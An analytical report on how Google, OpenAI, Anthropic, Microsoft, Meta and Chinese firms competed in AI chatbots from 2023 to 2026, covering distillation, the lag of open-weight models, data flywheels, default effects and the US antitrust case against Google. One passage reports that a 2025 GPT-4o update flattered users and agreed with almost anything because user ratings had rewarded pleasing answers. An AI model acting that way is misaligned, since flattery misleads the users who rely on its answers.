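Until April 2023 Google had two large AI research groups. Google Brain had helped to invent the Transformer. DeepMind was known for AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go, and was training its own language models alongside Google's. On 20 April Pichai merged the two into Google DeepMind, with DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, as chief executive and Jeff Dean as chief scientist. The merged group announced Gemini seven and a half months later.

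Several of Google's embarrassments over the next six months had little to do with how capable the model was. A launch video appeared to show Gemini talking with someone in real time about objects on a table, but Google had used still images and written prompts and edited the result. In February 2024 Google paused Gemini's ability to draw people after it produced racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Pichai told staff that the results were unacceptable. Google did not start restoring the feature until late August.

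In May 2024 Google added AI Overviews to search for American users. Within days, people were sharing one that recommended adding glue to pizza sauce and another that recommended eating a small rock every day. The glue came from an old joke on the forum Reddit and the rock from the satirical newspaper The Onion. The software had summarised both pages faithfully, so a stronger model might have helped only by recognising the jokes. Google then limited the use of satire and forum posts. Both failures came from the work of turning a model into a product, which Google was doing in a hurry.

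Google also moved the Gemini app team into Google DeepMind in October 2024, so that the chatbot and model teams had one boss. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, was the first Google model to score above everything OpenAI had on sale on Epoch AI's index. Google put Gemini 3 into search the day it was released that November, which it had been unwilling to do with Bard. Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI two weeks later. Google's lead did not last, and after Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 it released nothing above the Flash class until Argon. Argon scored 53 points, 23 more than its predecessor on the same tests.

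### How a capability reaches rivals

Until 2022, companies learned each other's techniques mainly through published research, which is how the Transformer reached OpenAI. After ChatGPT, the large American companies became more secretive. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, training data and method, citing competition and safety. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean had told Google's researchers to publish only after their work had gone into products.

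The spread of reasoning models shows that research still reached rivals by other means. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. To train one, engineers let it make many attempts at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, then adjust it to make the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1-preview and hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive position. But it did publish charts showing that accuracy rose with the time the model spent thinking, and rivals could conclude from them that the approach worked.

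DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its own training method in January 2025 along with R1's weights. In one experiment it trained a model using only automatic checks of its answers, with no human-written examples of reasoning. The model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71% during this training. DeepSeek's publication let anyone with enough chips try the kind of method that the leaders had kept secret.

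Google probably found much of this for itself. Its researchers had published a paper in January 2022 on prompting models to reason step by step, and DeepMind had used trial and error with automatic rewards to train AlphaGo. In July 2024, seven weeks before o1-preview, DeepMind announced that its systems had reached silver-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Google was already close to a reasoning model and may have needed only a reason to finish one. It released an early version of Flash Thinking in December 2024, 98 days after o1-preview.

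People take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and California, where most of these companies are based, generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, complained in an internal memo in 2023 that Google was already sharing everything with OpenAI through the researchers it lost. In August 2024 Google regained Shazeer and De Freitas through a deal with Character, the start-up they had left to found. Press reports put the price at about $2.7 billion, formally for a licence to Character's technology. Shazeer became one of three technical leads on Gemini. Google released Flash Thinking less than five months after the deal, but its other work on reasoning was so far advanced that nobody outside the company can say how much was due to him.

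Buying more computing is the most expensive way to catch up, but the amount needed fell over time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index in July 2024 and used about 1.8 times as much training computation, by Epoch AI's estimates. Five months later, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than both with less than a sixth of GPT-4's computation. More computation also did not make up for the lack of reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which did not reason before answering, used roughly a hundred times as much computation as DeepSeek-R1 and scored two points lower. These estimates are uncertain, but not by enough to explain a hundredfold difference.

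### Distillation

A company that distils a rival's model learns most if it can see the probability p that the model gives to each possible next token. It can then train its own model, with probabilities q, to minimise the sum of −p log q, and so learn from every token the rival's model might have produced. Commercial services mostly return only text, so the company uses the rival's answers as ordinary training data. This teaches its model less per token but requires only an account.

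Early attempts to imitate ChatGPT looked very successful. In March 2023 researchers from several universities released Vicuna, a version of Meta's leaked LLaMA model that they had trained on ChatGPT conversations from the ShareGPT website. Training cost $300, and in the researchers' rough evaluation Vicuna did about as well as Bard. In April a Berkeley group released Koala, which cost $100 to train. In more than half of the group's comparisons, people preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference.

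*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, May 2023), written by several of the people behind Koala, challenged the idea that a small model could match ChatGPT by training on its output. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters again thought the imitations were about as good as ChatGPT, but on tests of factual knowledge, programming and exam questions, imitation closed little or none of the gap. The small models copied ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure while getting more facts wrong. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that it was better to develop a stronger underlying model.

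That finding applies to small models copying chat, and it is now dated. DeepSeek trained open models from Meta and Alibaba on the written reasoning of its R1 model, and reported that the largest performed about as well as o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model. Written reasoning shows much more of the method than a polished reply does, which is presumably why companies started to hide their models' reasoning.

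In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still distilling American models to "free-ride" on their development. Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said that some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

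Both accusers had commercial reasons to make the charge, and Anthropic used it to argue for limits on chip exports to China. DeepSeek had earlier said that it did not deliberately train R1 on OpenAI's output, though the web pages it used contained some. The quantities in Anthropic's account are plausible, but they are small next to a full training set. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges come to 32 billion tokens, while DeepSeek-V3 was trained on nearly 15 trillion. That much text could teach a model how to use tools or lay out a proof, but the follower still has to build a large model of its own first and wait for the leader to release something worth copying.

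### How far behind the open-weight models are

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, so these models give a rough idea of what a company without secrets of its own can start from. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured their lag on the Progress Index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

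The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. On their release days, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer.

Most other measurements of the lag are larger. Epoch AI found an average of four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. It counts an open model as level if the closed model is not significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag grows to six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives six to seven months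 for computer security.

The choice of tests probably affects the estimated lag more than the method of counting does. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates that open models are 4 to 6 months behind on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Public questions end up in training data, and developers can practise on them. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October 2026 so that 60% of it relied on private questions or answers, the gap between the best open model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. The smaller estimates therefore probably understate the lag. A reasonable estimate for general ability is four to eight months, still shorter than the year Google took to match GPT-4.

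### The "no moat" memo

Sernau's 2023 memo made the boldest forecast about copying. He had been watching volunteers improve LLaMA week by week, and he argued that they would overtake both Google and OpenAI. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked memo on 4 May that year as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that they disagreed with it, and Fortune (2023) named Sernau as its author. A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's sense, is whatever protects a business from competitors.

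Much of Sernau's case rested on a technique called LoRA, which trains a small correction to a model's parameters instead of changing all of them. A layer's parameters form a grid, say 4,000 by 4,000, or 16 million numbers. LoRA represents the change to that grid as the product of two thin grids, 4,000 by 8 and 8 by 4,000, which together have 64,000 numbers. Training 250 times fewer numbers takes little enough computation to do on a home computer. Sernau inferred that many people making quick improvements to small models would beat a company retraining giant ones.

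Sernau was badly wrong about the timing. According to SemiAnalysis, which had published his memo, open models did not catch up even with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cheaper model behind the free ChatGPT, until July 2024, fifteen months after he wrote it. On the firm's composite of four tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored 75.7 and Meta's Llama 2, the best-known open model of 2023, only 39.9. Llama 3.1 405B closed the gap, and DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4o that December. Both were enormous models that well-funded companies had trained from scratch, the approach the memo advised against. Sernau had judged the volunteers' models by comparisons like Vicuna's and Koala's, and three weeks after the leak the Berkeley study explained why such comparisons made them look better than they were.

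He also wrote that people would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was comparable. OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025, even though DeepSeek's models were free to download. Many customers were evidently paying for models that were months ahead of the open ones, or to have someone else run the machines.

He was more accurate about secrecy. He thought that neither company could keep a technological advantage for long, and the table of delays supports this, although the challengers were mostly other rich companies. Google also took some of his advice, and since February 2024 it has published the weights of its smaller models under the name Gemma, as he had urged.

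### Whether user data keeps a leader ahead

ChatGPT's early lead gave OpenAI far more conversations with users than anyone else had, and many people expected this data to keep competitors from catching up. They argued that more users produce more data, which improves the product and attracts more users, a loop known in the industry as a data flywheel.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models one version of this loop. An incumbent developer sells access to its model in the first period. A separate company, the deployer, adapts the model into an application, such as a programming tool. In the second period an entrant offers a rival model at a low price, and the deployer either stays or switches. The incumbent chooses a high or low fee and its openness η, which is how much it reveals to help others adapt its model.

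Openness increases use of the incumbent's model in the first period but can help the entrant in the second. A deployer that achieves quality Q in the first period pays cQ²/(1 + η), where η is the incumbent's openness, so more openness means a better application and more usage. But some of what the incumbent reveals also makes the entrant's model easier to adapt. The deployer also learns the incumbent's model by using it, which lowers its later costs with that model by a factor of 1 + kQ, where k is the strength of this flywheel effect. If both developers offer the same terms in the second period, the deployer stays with the incumbent when kQ is at least η, meaning that its experience lowers the cost of using the incumbent's model at least as much as the incumbent's openness lowers the cost of adapting the entrant's.

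Xu and colleagues show that the incumbent has only three strategies worth considering. Under Harvest, it charges the high fee, opens up fully and lets the deployer leave. Under Defend, it charges the high fee but limits its openness just enough to keep the deployer. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee, so that the deployer uses the model heavily and learns enough to stay even though the incumbent is fairly open. The profits below come from one of the paper's examples, in which the deployer earns 5 per unit of use, the fees are 2.5 and 0.5, c is 1 and full openness is 1.5.

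| Flywheel strength k | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **7.8** | 6.8 | 5.1 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.8 | **7.9** | 7.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.8 | 8.6 | **9.0** | 1.29 |

Harvest is most profitable when k is below 0.192, Defend when it is between 0.192 and about 0.237, and Dominate when it is higher. Openness therefore drops sharply and then recovers as the flywheel strengthens. A law requiring full openness could backfire at the top of the range. With k at 0.25, even the low fee would no longer keep the deployer, so the incumbent would return to charging 2.5 and first-period use would fall by about 40%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when the early loss outweighs the later gain from easier switching.

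The flywheel in this analysis is weaker than the one people had in mind for ChatGPT. It makes the deployer better at using an AI model but doesn't change the model. The analysis also assumes that rival models are about equally capable, and it concerns companies that build on someone else's model, whereas OpenAI runs both the model and the chatbot. The mechanism may well help explain why business customers stay with a supplier, but it doesn't show whether conversations with the public make the next GPT better than the next Gemini.

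The record of releases suggests that a large base of chatbot users has not made a decisive difference. Bard drew a small fraction of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2023, yet Google had roughly matched GPT-4 by the following spring. DeepSeek had hardly any chatbot users outside China before it matched o1-preview. The training that produced reasoning models relies on problems with checkable answers, which a company can buy or generate without having any users.

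Feedback from users can improve a narrow product. Cursor, a programming tool, reported in September 2025 that it had retrained its code-suggestion model on whether programmers accepted each suggestion. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. Feedback from general conversation is less reliable. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had begun to flatter users and agree with almost anything. It traced part of the fault to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had favored answers that pleased them.

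Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) raises the possibility that closed laboratories will pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from users as they work. Long tasks in programming or office software end in a result that the user keeps or throws away, a signal much closer to Cursor's than to a thumbs-up. If that works on general models, the companies with the most users doing work with them would gain an advantage that rivals could not copy by reading papers or hiring researchers. One company's lead would then grow from release to release, which had not happened as of December 2026.

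## What other large platforms and late entrants achieved, 2023 to 2026

Some of Google's experience may be specific to a company that depends on search advertising. Other large companies launched chatbots in the same years with different models and audiences, as did a few companies with almost no audience. The table lists each product's public launch date, the model it first ran on and the people its owner could already reach.

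| Product | Opened | First model | Existing reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, later Copilot (Microsoft) | February 2023, by waiting list | GPT-4, from OpenAI | 1.4 billion Windows devices |
| Claude (Anthropic) | July 2023 | Its own | None |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | August 2023 | Its own | Over 600 million daily users of the video app Douyin |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | August 2023, after a March preview | Its own | Over 600 million monthly users of its search app |
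| Meta AI (Meta) | September 2023, United States | Its own, built on Llama 2 | Over 3 billion daily users of its apps |
| Grok (xAI) | November 2023, paying users of X | Its own | Several hundred million monthly users of X, formerly Twitter |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | May 2024 | Its own, with DeepSeek-R1 from 2025 | 1.3 billion monthly users of WeChat |
| Alexa+ (Amazon) | March 2025, by invitation | Amazon's and Anthropic's | 600 million Alexa devices |
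| Qwen app (Alibaba) | November 2025, as a relaunch | Its own | Shopping and payment apps with hundreds of millions of users each |

### Microsoft's Bing Chat and Copilot

Microsoft is the clearest test of whether a strong model and a large existing business are enough to win users, because it did not have to build a model to match OpenAI's. It had invested in OpenAI since 2019 and could use its newest models. Bing Chat ran on GPT-4 from 7 February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name, so for those weeks Microsoft's search engine had the best chatbot model open to the public.

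After the new Bing launched, Bing passed 100 million daily users for the first time, according to IBTimes UK's *Bing market share stagnant since its debut, new statistics show*. But the web analytics firm StatCounter estimated its share of searches worldwide at 3.03% in January 2023 and 2.99% in July. TechRadar's *Is Bing AI helping in the fight against Google?* (2023) reported a dip to 2.76% in April. In the United States, Bing's share was 6.35% in the month of the launch and 6.47% in July, according to Search Engine Land's *The new Bing has failed to take any market share from Google* (2023).

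Microsoft disputed these figures, saying that outside firms missed people who went straight to Bing's chat page. The objection had merit, because StatCounter counts the visitors that search engines send to other websites, so it misses people who get a full answer from a chatbot and don't click through. But YipitData counted Bing's visitors instead and also found little change, with 95.7 million in February, 99.2 million in April and 97.7 million in June, excluding phones and China.

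The Wall Street Journal put part of the blame on Microsoft's handling of the launch, according to the Benton Institute's summary, *Even AI Hasn’t Helped Microsoft’s Bing Chip Away at Google’s Search Dominance* (2023). Microsoft kept a waiting list until May, at first tied the chatbot to its own browser, Edge, and cut conversations short after early testers got hostile and lovelorn replies. These problems can't explain Bing's slow growth in later years, when anyone could use the chatbot freely. Bing finished 2023 with 3.4% of global search, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Gained Less Than 1% Market Share Since Adding Bing Chat*. By September 2026 it had about 4.5%, according to a rough figure in *Bing in 2026* (2026), from the public-relations trade site Everything-PR. Bing therefore gained about one and a half points in the three and a half years after the chatbot's launch,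 and it is unclear how much of that gain came from the chatbot.

Microsoft now reports its search advertising revenue together with LinkedIn's, which makes it much less useful for judging Bing. The combined revenue grew by 10% to about $6.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Microsoft's search and ad sales, now with LinkedIn, gain 10% to $6.6bn*). Google's search revenue grew by 12% in the same quarter, so Microsoft shows no sign of taking advertisers from Google.

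In November 2023 Microsoft renamed the chatbot Copilot and added assistants of the same name to Windows and the Office programs. Office is a very strong channel, since hundreds of millions of people use Word, Excel or Outlook at work. According to *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* (Vivek, 2026), fewer than 4.5% of Microsoft's commercial Office customers pay for Copilot, and far fewer return to it every week. The price accounts for some of this. Microsoft launched the business version at $30 per person per month, and an employer decides whether to buy it.

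Quality probably accounts for more. In the summer of 2025, customers complained that Copilot was buggy and poor at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint, according to Parekh (2026), a newsletter that draws on reporting by The Information. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, proposed paying Anthropic for its models, which he says was "heresy" at the time. Copilot now sends each task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft itself. In August 2026 Microsoft also began merging its consumer and business versions into one app (PYMNTS, *Microsoft Unifies Consumer and Enterprise Copilot in Push for Single AI Platform*, 2026). These changes suggest that Microsoft was not satisfied with how people were using Copilot.

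### Meta, Apple and Amazon

Meta had the widest reach of any company in the table and reported the most chatbot users. In April 2024 it put Meta AI, running on its new Llama 3 model, into the search bars of Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In May 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that Meta AI had a billion monthly users. ChatGPT reached a billion only in June 2026, according to 林 (2026), *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*.

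Hardly anyone concluded that Meta had overtaken OpenAI. A monthly count includes anyone who tapped the assistant once while looking for a friend's messages, and Meta did not say how often people came back. Few people chose Meta's assistant when they had to pick an app. 林 reports that the research firm Sensor Tower estimated a share below 5% for every assistant app other than ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude at the end of May 2026.

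Meta also used its control of WhatsApp to keep rival chatbots out. In October 2025 it changed the app's rules to bar general-purpose chatbots starting in January 2026. OpenAI had to withdraw ChatGPT, which it said more than 50 million people had used on WhatsApp. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the rule while it investigated.

Apple, by contrast, had distribution but no chatbot of its own. In June 2024 it showed a version of Siri, its voice assistant, that could draw on a user's own messages and carry out tasks across apps, but in March 2025 it postponed that version. From December 2024 Siri could pass questions to ChatGPT, so one of the world's largest incumbents was distributing the first mover's chatbot. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini. Press reports put the price at about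 $1 billion a year, compared with the $20 billion that Google paid Apple in 2022 to be the default search engine on its products. Apple could be late without much harm because a chatbot makes an iPhone more useful and takes no revenue from it, and because Apple could choose among several suppliers, which is consistent with Teece's account of complementary assets.

Amazon demonstrated Alexa running on a large language model in September 2023 but did not begin letting customers use it until March 2025. The new models were less predictable than the old software at simple commands such as switching off a light, and mistakes of that kind annoy users more than a clumsy sentence from a chatbot does. The new version, Alexa+, comes free with Amazon's Prime subscription, and Amazon opened it to everyone in the United States in February 2026. Amazon said that people talked to Alexa+ two to three times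 as much as to the old Alexa, but that figure describes people who already had an Alexa device and is little evidence of whether anyone gave up ChatGPT.

### Chinese platforms without ChatGPT

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China. The Chinese market therefore shows what happens among incumbents when the first mover is absent.

Baidu, the leading Chinese search company, previewed Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, before any other large Chinese company had shown a chatbot and five days before Google opened Bard. But regulators had to approve chatbots before the public could use them, and they cleared Baidu's and several rivals' together at the end of August, so Baidu's five-month lead did not let it reach the public first. Baidu charged for its best model from November 2023, while ByteDance kept its chatbot, Doubao, free and promoted it heavily on Douyin. One tracking site estimated that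 by November 2024 Doubao had about 60 million monthly users and Ernie Bot about 13 million. Baidu made Ernie Bot free in April 2025.

DeepSeek's app then rose to the top of the ranking in a few weeks. The company had no consumer business and bought almost no advertising, but its R1 model matched the best American reasoning model of the previous autumn and cost nothing to use. The data firm QuestMobile counted 194 million monthly users for DeepSeek in March 2025, against 116 million for Doubao and about 42 million for Tencent's Yuanbao. Yuanbao trailed even though Tencent had added R1 to it in February, advertised it widely, and owned a messaging app that almost every Chinese adult uses.

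By September 2025 Doubao had 172 million users, DeepSeek had fallen to 145 million and Yuanbao had about 33 million. DeepSeek released few new features after R1, and its service was often overloaded. ByteDance kept adding features to Doubao that people use daily, such as voice calls and image tools. Tencent's result is the hardest to explain by distribution alone, because it had the reach and, thanks to the open-weight R1, the quality too. From April 2025 WeChat users could add Yuanbao as a contact and chat with it there without installing its app. The app counts may miss some of those users, so Yuanbao's real audience was perhaps larger. But people had to add the contact themselves, and they could get R1 in many other places.

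Alibaba arrived last, relaunching its chatbot as the Qwen app in November 2025 after little success since 2023. It tied the app to its shopping, travel and payment services, and said that the app passed 100 million monthly users within two months. The company then set aside 3 billion yuan, more than $400 million, for giveaways around the Lunar New Year, so later user counts are a poor guide to how people use the app without such incentives.

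### Claude and Grok

Claude's share of visits to generative-AI websites rose from 2.3% in October 2025 to 11.5% in October 2026, according to Similarweb estimates reported by 林. It gained 9.2 percentage points, while Gemini, which had Google's search engine, browser and phone software behind it, gained 10.6. Companies outside the top three, including Microsoft, Meta and xAI, shared the remaining 8.6%. These figures leave out apps and assistants built into other products, which matters a great deal for Meta and Microsoft. They also leave out much of Claude's use, since programmers often run it from a command line.

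Any explanation of the rise has to rest on timing, because Similarweb's numbers don't show its cause. Programmers were the first large group to favour Claude. Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that reads and edits a whole project and runs the resulting program, to a limited group in February 2025 and to everyone that May. In January 2026 it released Cowork, which applies the same approach to documents and spreadsheets. People who pay for help with their work have a stronger reason to compare chatbots than people who want a recipe, and they can quickly tell which one fails.

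In February 2026 Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl that Claude would carry no advertisements, just as OpenAI was starting to test them in ChatGPT. At the end of that month Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the US government responded by ordering its agencies to stop using the company's products. Within a day or so Claude was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Sensor Tower still put Claude's share of the assistant-app market at 10.3% at the end of May, though a political dispute would not normally keep new users for long. Most plausibly, work tools built the user base, the dispute led a much wider public to try Claude, and many of them found it good enough to stay.

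Claude also had some distribution. Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic and sell its models to their cloud customers, and Microsoft now offers Claude inside Copilot. But Anthropic had no consumer product that could introduce Claude to people who had not sought it out.

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok in November 2023 for paying subscribers to X and opened it to all X users in December 2024. Several rapid releases kept it close to the state of the art, and it can read posts on X as they appear, which rivals cannot do as easily. Sensor Tower nonetheless estimates that its share of the assistant market stayed below 5%. Claude is now well ahead of Grok, although it never had an audience like the one X provided.

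### How defaults work

Bing's failure to grow raises the question of why people stay with the search engine they have. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on this question with 2,354 American desktop users, 96% of whom did most of their searching on Google. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. A control group carried on as usual, and its search habits did not change.

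One group had to choose a search engine and got help setting it up. Only 1.2% of the Google users in this group chose Bing. If inertia alone had kept people on Google, far more would have switched with this help.

Another group was offered money, usually $10, to use Bing for 14 days and then had to choose a search engine for themselves. Of the Google users offered $10, 58% took it, and 33% of those who switched kept Bing when the payments stopped. That is about 19% of those offered the money, compared with 1.2% of those who chose without trying Bing first. Of those who stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected.

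The experimenters offered a third group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. After that, the experimenters gave no more instructions, and anyone who wanted Google back had to change the setting. Among those who accepted, Bing's share fell from 100% to 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. Of those still using Bing at the end, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or had been too lazy to.

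Allcott and colleagues fit a model to these results in which people leave the default only if they are paying attention and expect the gain to exceed the trouble of switching. They estimate that the trouble is negligible but that 34% of users are persistently inattentive. If s is the share of attentive users who think the default is better, the default keeps about 0.34 + 0.66s of all users, or 67% when s is one half. They also estimate that the median user of Google's Chrome browser would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after having tried it. This 21-cent drop changes the choices of many users because so many are close to indifferent.

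The experiment explains the Bing Chat result well. Google's users had a low opinion of Bing and nothing prompted them to reconsider, so few of the people Bing needed to persuade saw its improvement. The experimenters also made Bing worse for some participants by reversing the order of its results. Bing's share fell by 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be anything from nothing to about nine points. Users may respond just as weakly when a search engine gets better.

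It is less certain how far this applies to chatbots. The participants were survey-takers on desktop computers, richer and better educated than the average American, and several of the researchers have worked for Microsoft or consulted for Google. A browser also has one default search engine, whereas a person can keep several chatbots open. Still, the finding that people underrate what they have not tried ought to apply at least as strongly to a chatbot, whose quality is hard to judge without using it. That would have helped ChatGPT in early 2023, when it was the chatbot people were most likely to have tried.

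### The US case against Google

Defaults were also central to the American government's lawsuit over Google's search business. On 5 August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside search results. Google paid Apple, other browser makers, phone manufacturers and carriers more than $26 billion a year to be the default search engine. About half of American searches went through places covered by these contracts, according to the US Department of Justice's appeal brief (2026), which is one side's account but cites the ruling throughout. Another 20% came through copies of Chrome that users downloaded themselves, where Google is also the default.

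The court reasoned that the contracts deprived rivals of user data. Search engines use data on what people click to improve their results, and Google trained one of its ranking signals on 13 months of user data that Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect. The payments also gave Apple a reason not to build its own search engine.

No witness at the 2023 trial described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. The government submitted a chart, the US Department of Justice's *StatCounter US General Search Engine Shares, Sept. 2022-Sept. 2023* (2023), that marked the launches of ChatGPT, the new Bing and Bard against each search engine's monthly share. When the same court considered remedies in 2025, the first witness talked almost entirely about chatbots. In his opinion of 2 September (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), Mehta wrote that chatbots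 were "not yet close to replacing" search engines but might still change the market, and he sought to stop Google from extending its dominance to chatbots.

Mehta barred Google from exclusive contracts for the Gemini app as well as for search, Chrome and Google Assistant. Google may not require phone makers to take Gemini to get its app store, or tie payments for one product to the placement of another. It also may not require a partner to keep Gemini for more than a year to earn its payments, or forbid the partner to carry a rival chatbot. But Google may still pay for placement, and it had already begun paying Samsung in January 2025 to preinstall Gemini on its phones. Mehta refused to ban such payments because losing them could cripple some of the companies that receive them. He also refused to make Google sell Chrome.

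Google must also give "qualified competitors" a one-time copy of parts of its search index and some of the data it collects on how people use search, though not its advertising data. It must supply them with search results and text advertisements for five years while they build their own. This supply is capped at 40% of a competitor's queries in the first year, and the cap falls over time. Chatbot makers can qualify. A later ruling, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), limits the terms on AI to products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics. It lists OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that will have no trouble qualifying. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified that Google had turned down OpenAI's request for access to search results in 2024.

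The experiment supports Mehta's decision to reject choice screens, which ask users to pick a search engine, for lack of evidence that they help competition. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the screens would add only 1.3 percentage points to Bing's share. They disagree with him about data, and estimate that access to Google's data would raise the proportion of Bing's results that people click from 23.5% to 24.8%, with almost no effect on market share. They call this their most speculative result, and it covers only the benefit of extra click and query data to a search engine that is already large. A chatbot company with no search index might gain much more. Mehta ordered nothing like the measure they favour, which would make Bing the default when someone first installs a browser and ask the person to choose later, after trying it. They estimate that this would lower Google's share by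 15 points without making users worse off overall.

Both sides appealed. Google filed its notice in January 2026 and asked to suspend the ruling during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). It argues that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it was the best search engine and that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square" (MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*). The Justice Department and the states want the payment ban that Mehta refused. In their October brief, they argue that chatbots have created an opportunity for competition that may disappear if Google can keep spending its monopoly profits on defaults. The two sides jointly asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search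 Appeal*. The court's decision could change the limits on distributing Gemini.

### When distribution was enough

Distribution reliably got people to try a chatbot. Meta AI reached a billion monthly users because Meta put a free assistant where people were already typing, and it seems unlikely that Meta could have reached that number any other way. ByteDance and Alibaba also drew many users from their large audiences, but both had to advertise, and Alibaba also had to hand out money. All three companies gave the assistant away and asked nobody to give up another product.

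Distribution helped much less when people had to change a habit or pay. Searchers had to leave Google to use Bing Chat, and Copilot cost employers $30 a month. Yuanbao's app lost users even though Tencent owned WeChat, which suggests that an existing audience helps much less if people have to seek out the chatbot. Bard had the same problem in 2023, when Google kept it out of the search box.

ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Claude also won large audiences without a consumer platform behind them, each when it offered something people could not easily get elsewhere. DeepSeek lost ground once others offered the same thing.

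These cases are weak evidence for a general rule, because there are only about a dozen of them and they are not independent. Bing Chat ran on OpenAI's model, Yuanbao ran on DeepSeek's, and Copilot and Alexa+ both run partly on Anthropic's. The companies also chose different prices, dates and designs, so almost no two differ only in distribution. China's market differs from the American one because ChatGPT is absent and regulators play a different role. The user counts come from different firms that count different things.

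Among chatbots from companies without a large platform, people tend to remember the successes. Inflection, a well-funded American start-up, launched a chatbot called Pi in May 2023 and had about six million monthly users when Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024. Many smaller chatbots disappeared with less notice. Golder and Tellis found that older studies had overrated pioneers by leaving out the firms that failed, and a comparison that includes Claude but omits Pi overrates late entrants in the same way. Counting the failures would probably make distribution look more valuable than it does here, because a weak chatbot can survive for years at Microsoft or Meta while the company improves it, but not at a start-up.

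## Where the users went, 2023 to 2026

Unlike Claude or DeepSeek, Gemini belonged to a company with billions of existing users, and from 2024 its models were close to OpenAI's. Google had never said how many people used Bard, but in 2025 it began publishing the number of monthly users of the Gemini app. OpenAI had been announcing ChatGPT's weekly users since 2023. The table below shows both companies' own figures. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* collects many of OpenAI's milestones, and 林 and Rijo track Google's.

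| Date | ChatGPT, users per week | Gemini app, users per month |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | not published |
| August 2024 | 200 million | not published |
| February 2025 | 400 million | not published |
| May 2025 | not published | 400 million |
| July 2025 | 700 million | 450 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 650 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 750 million |
| August 2026 | 1 billion | 1 billion |
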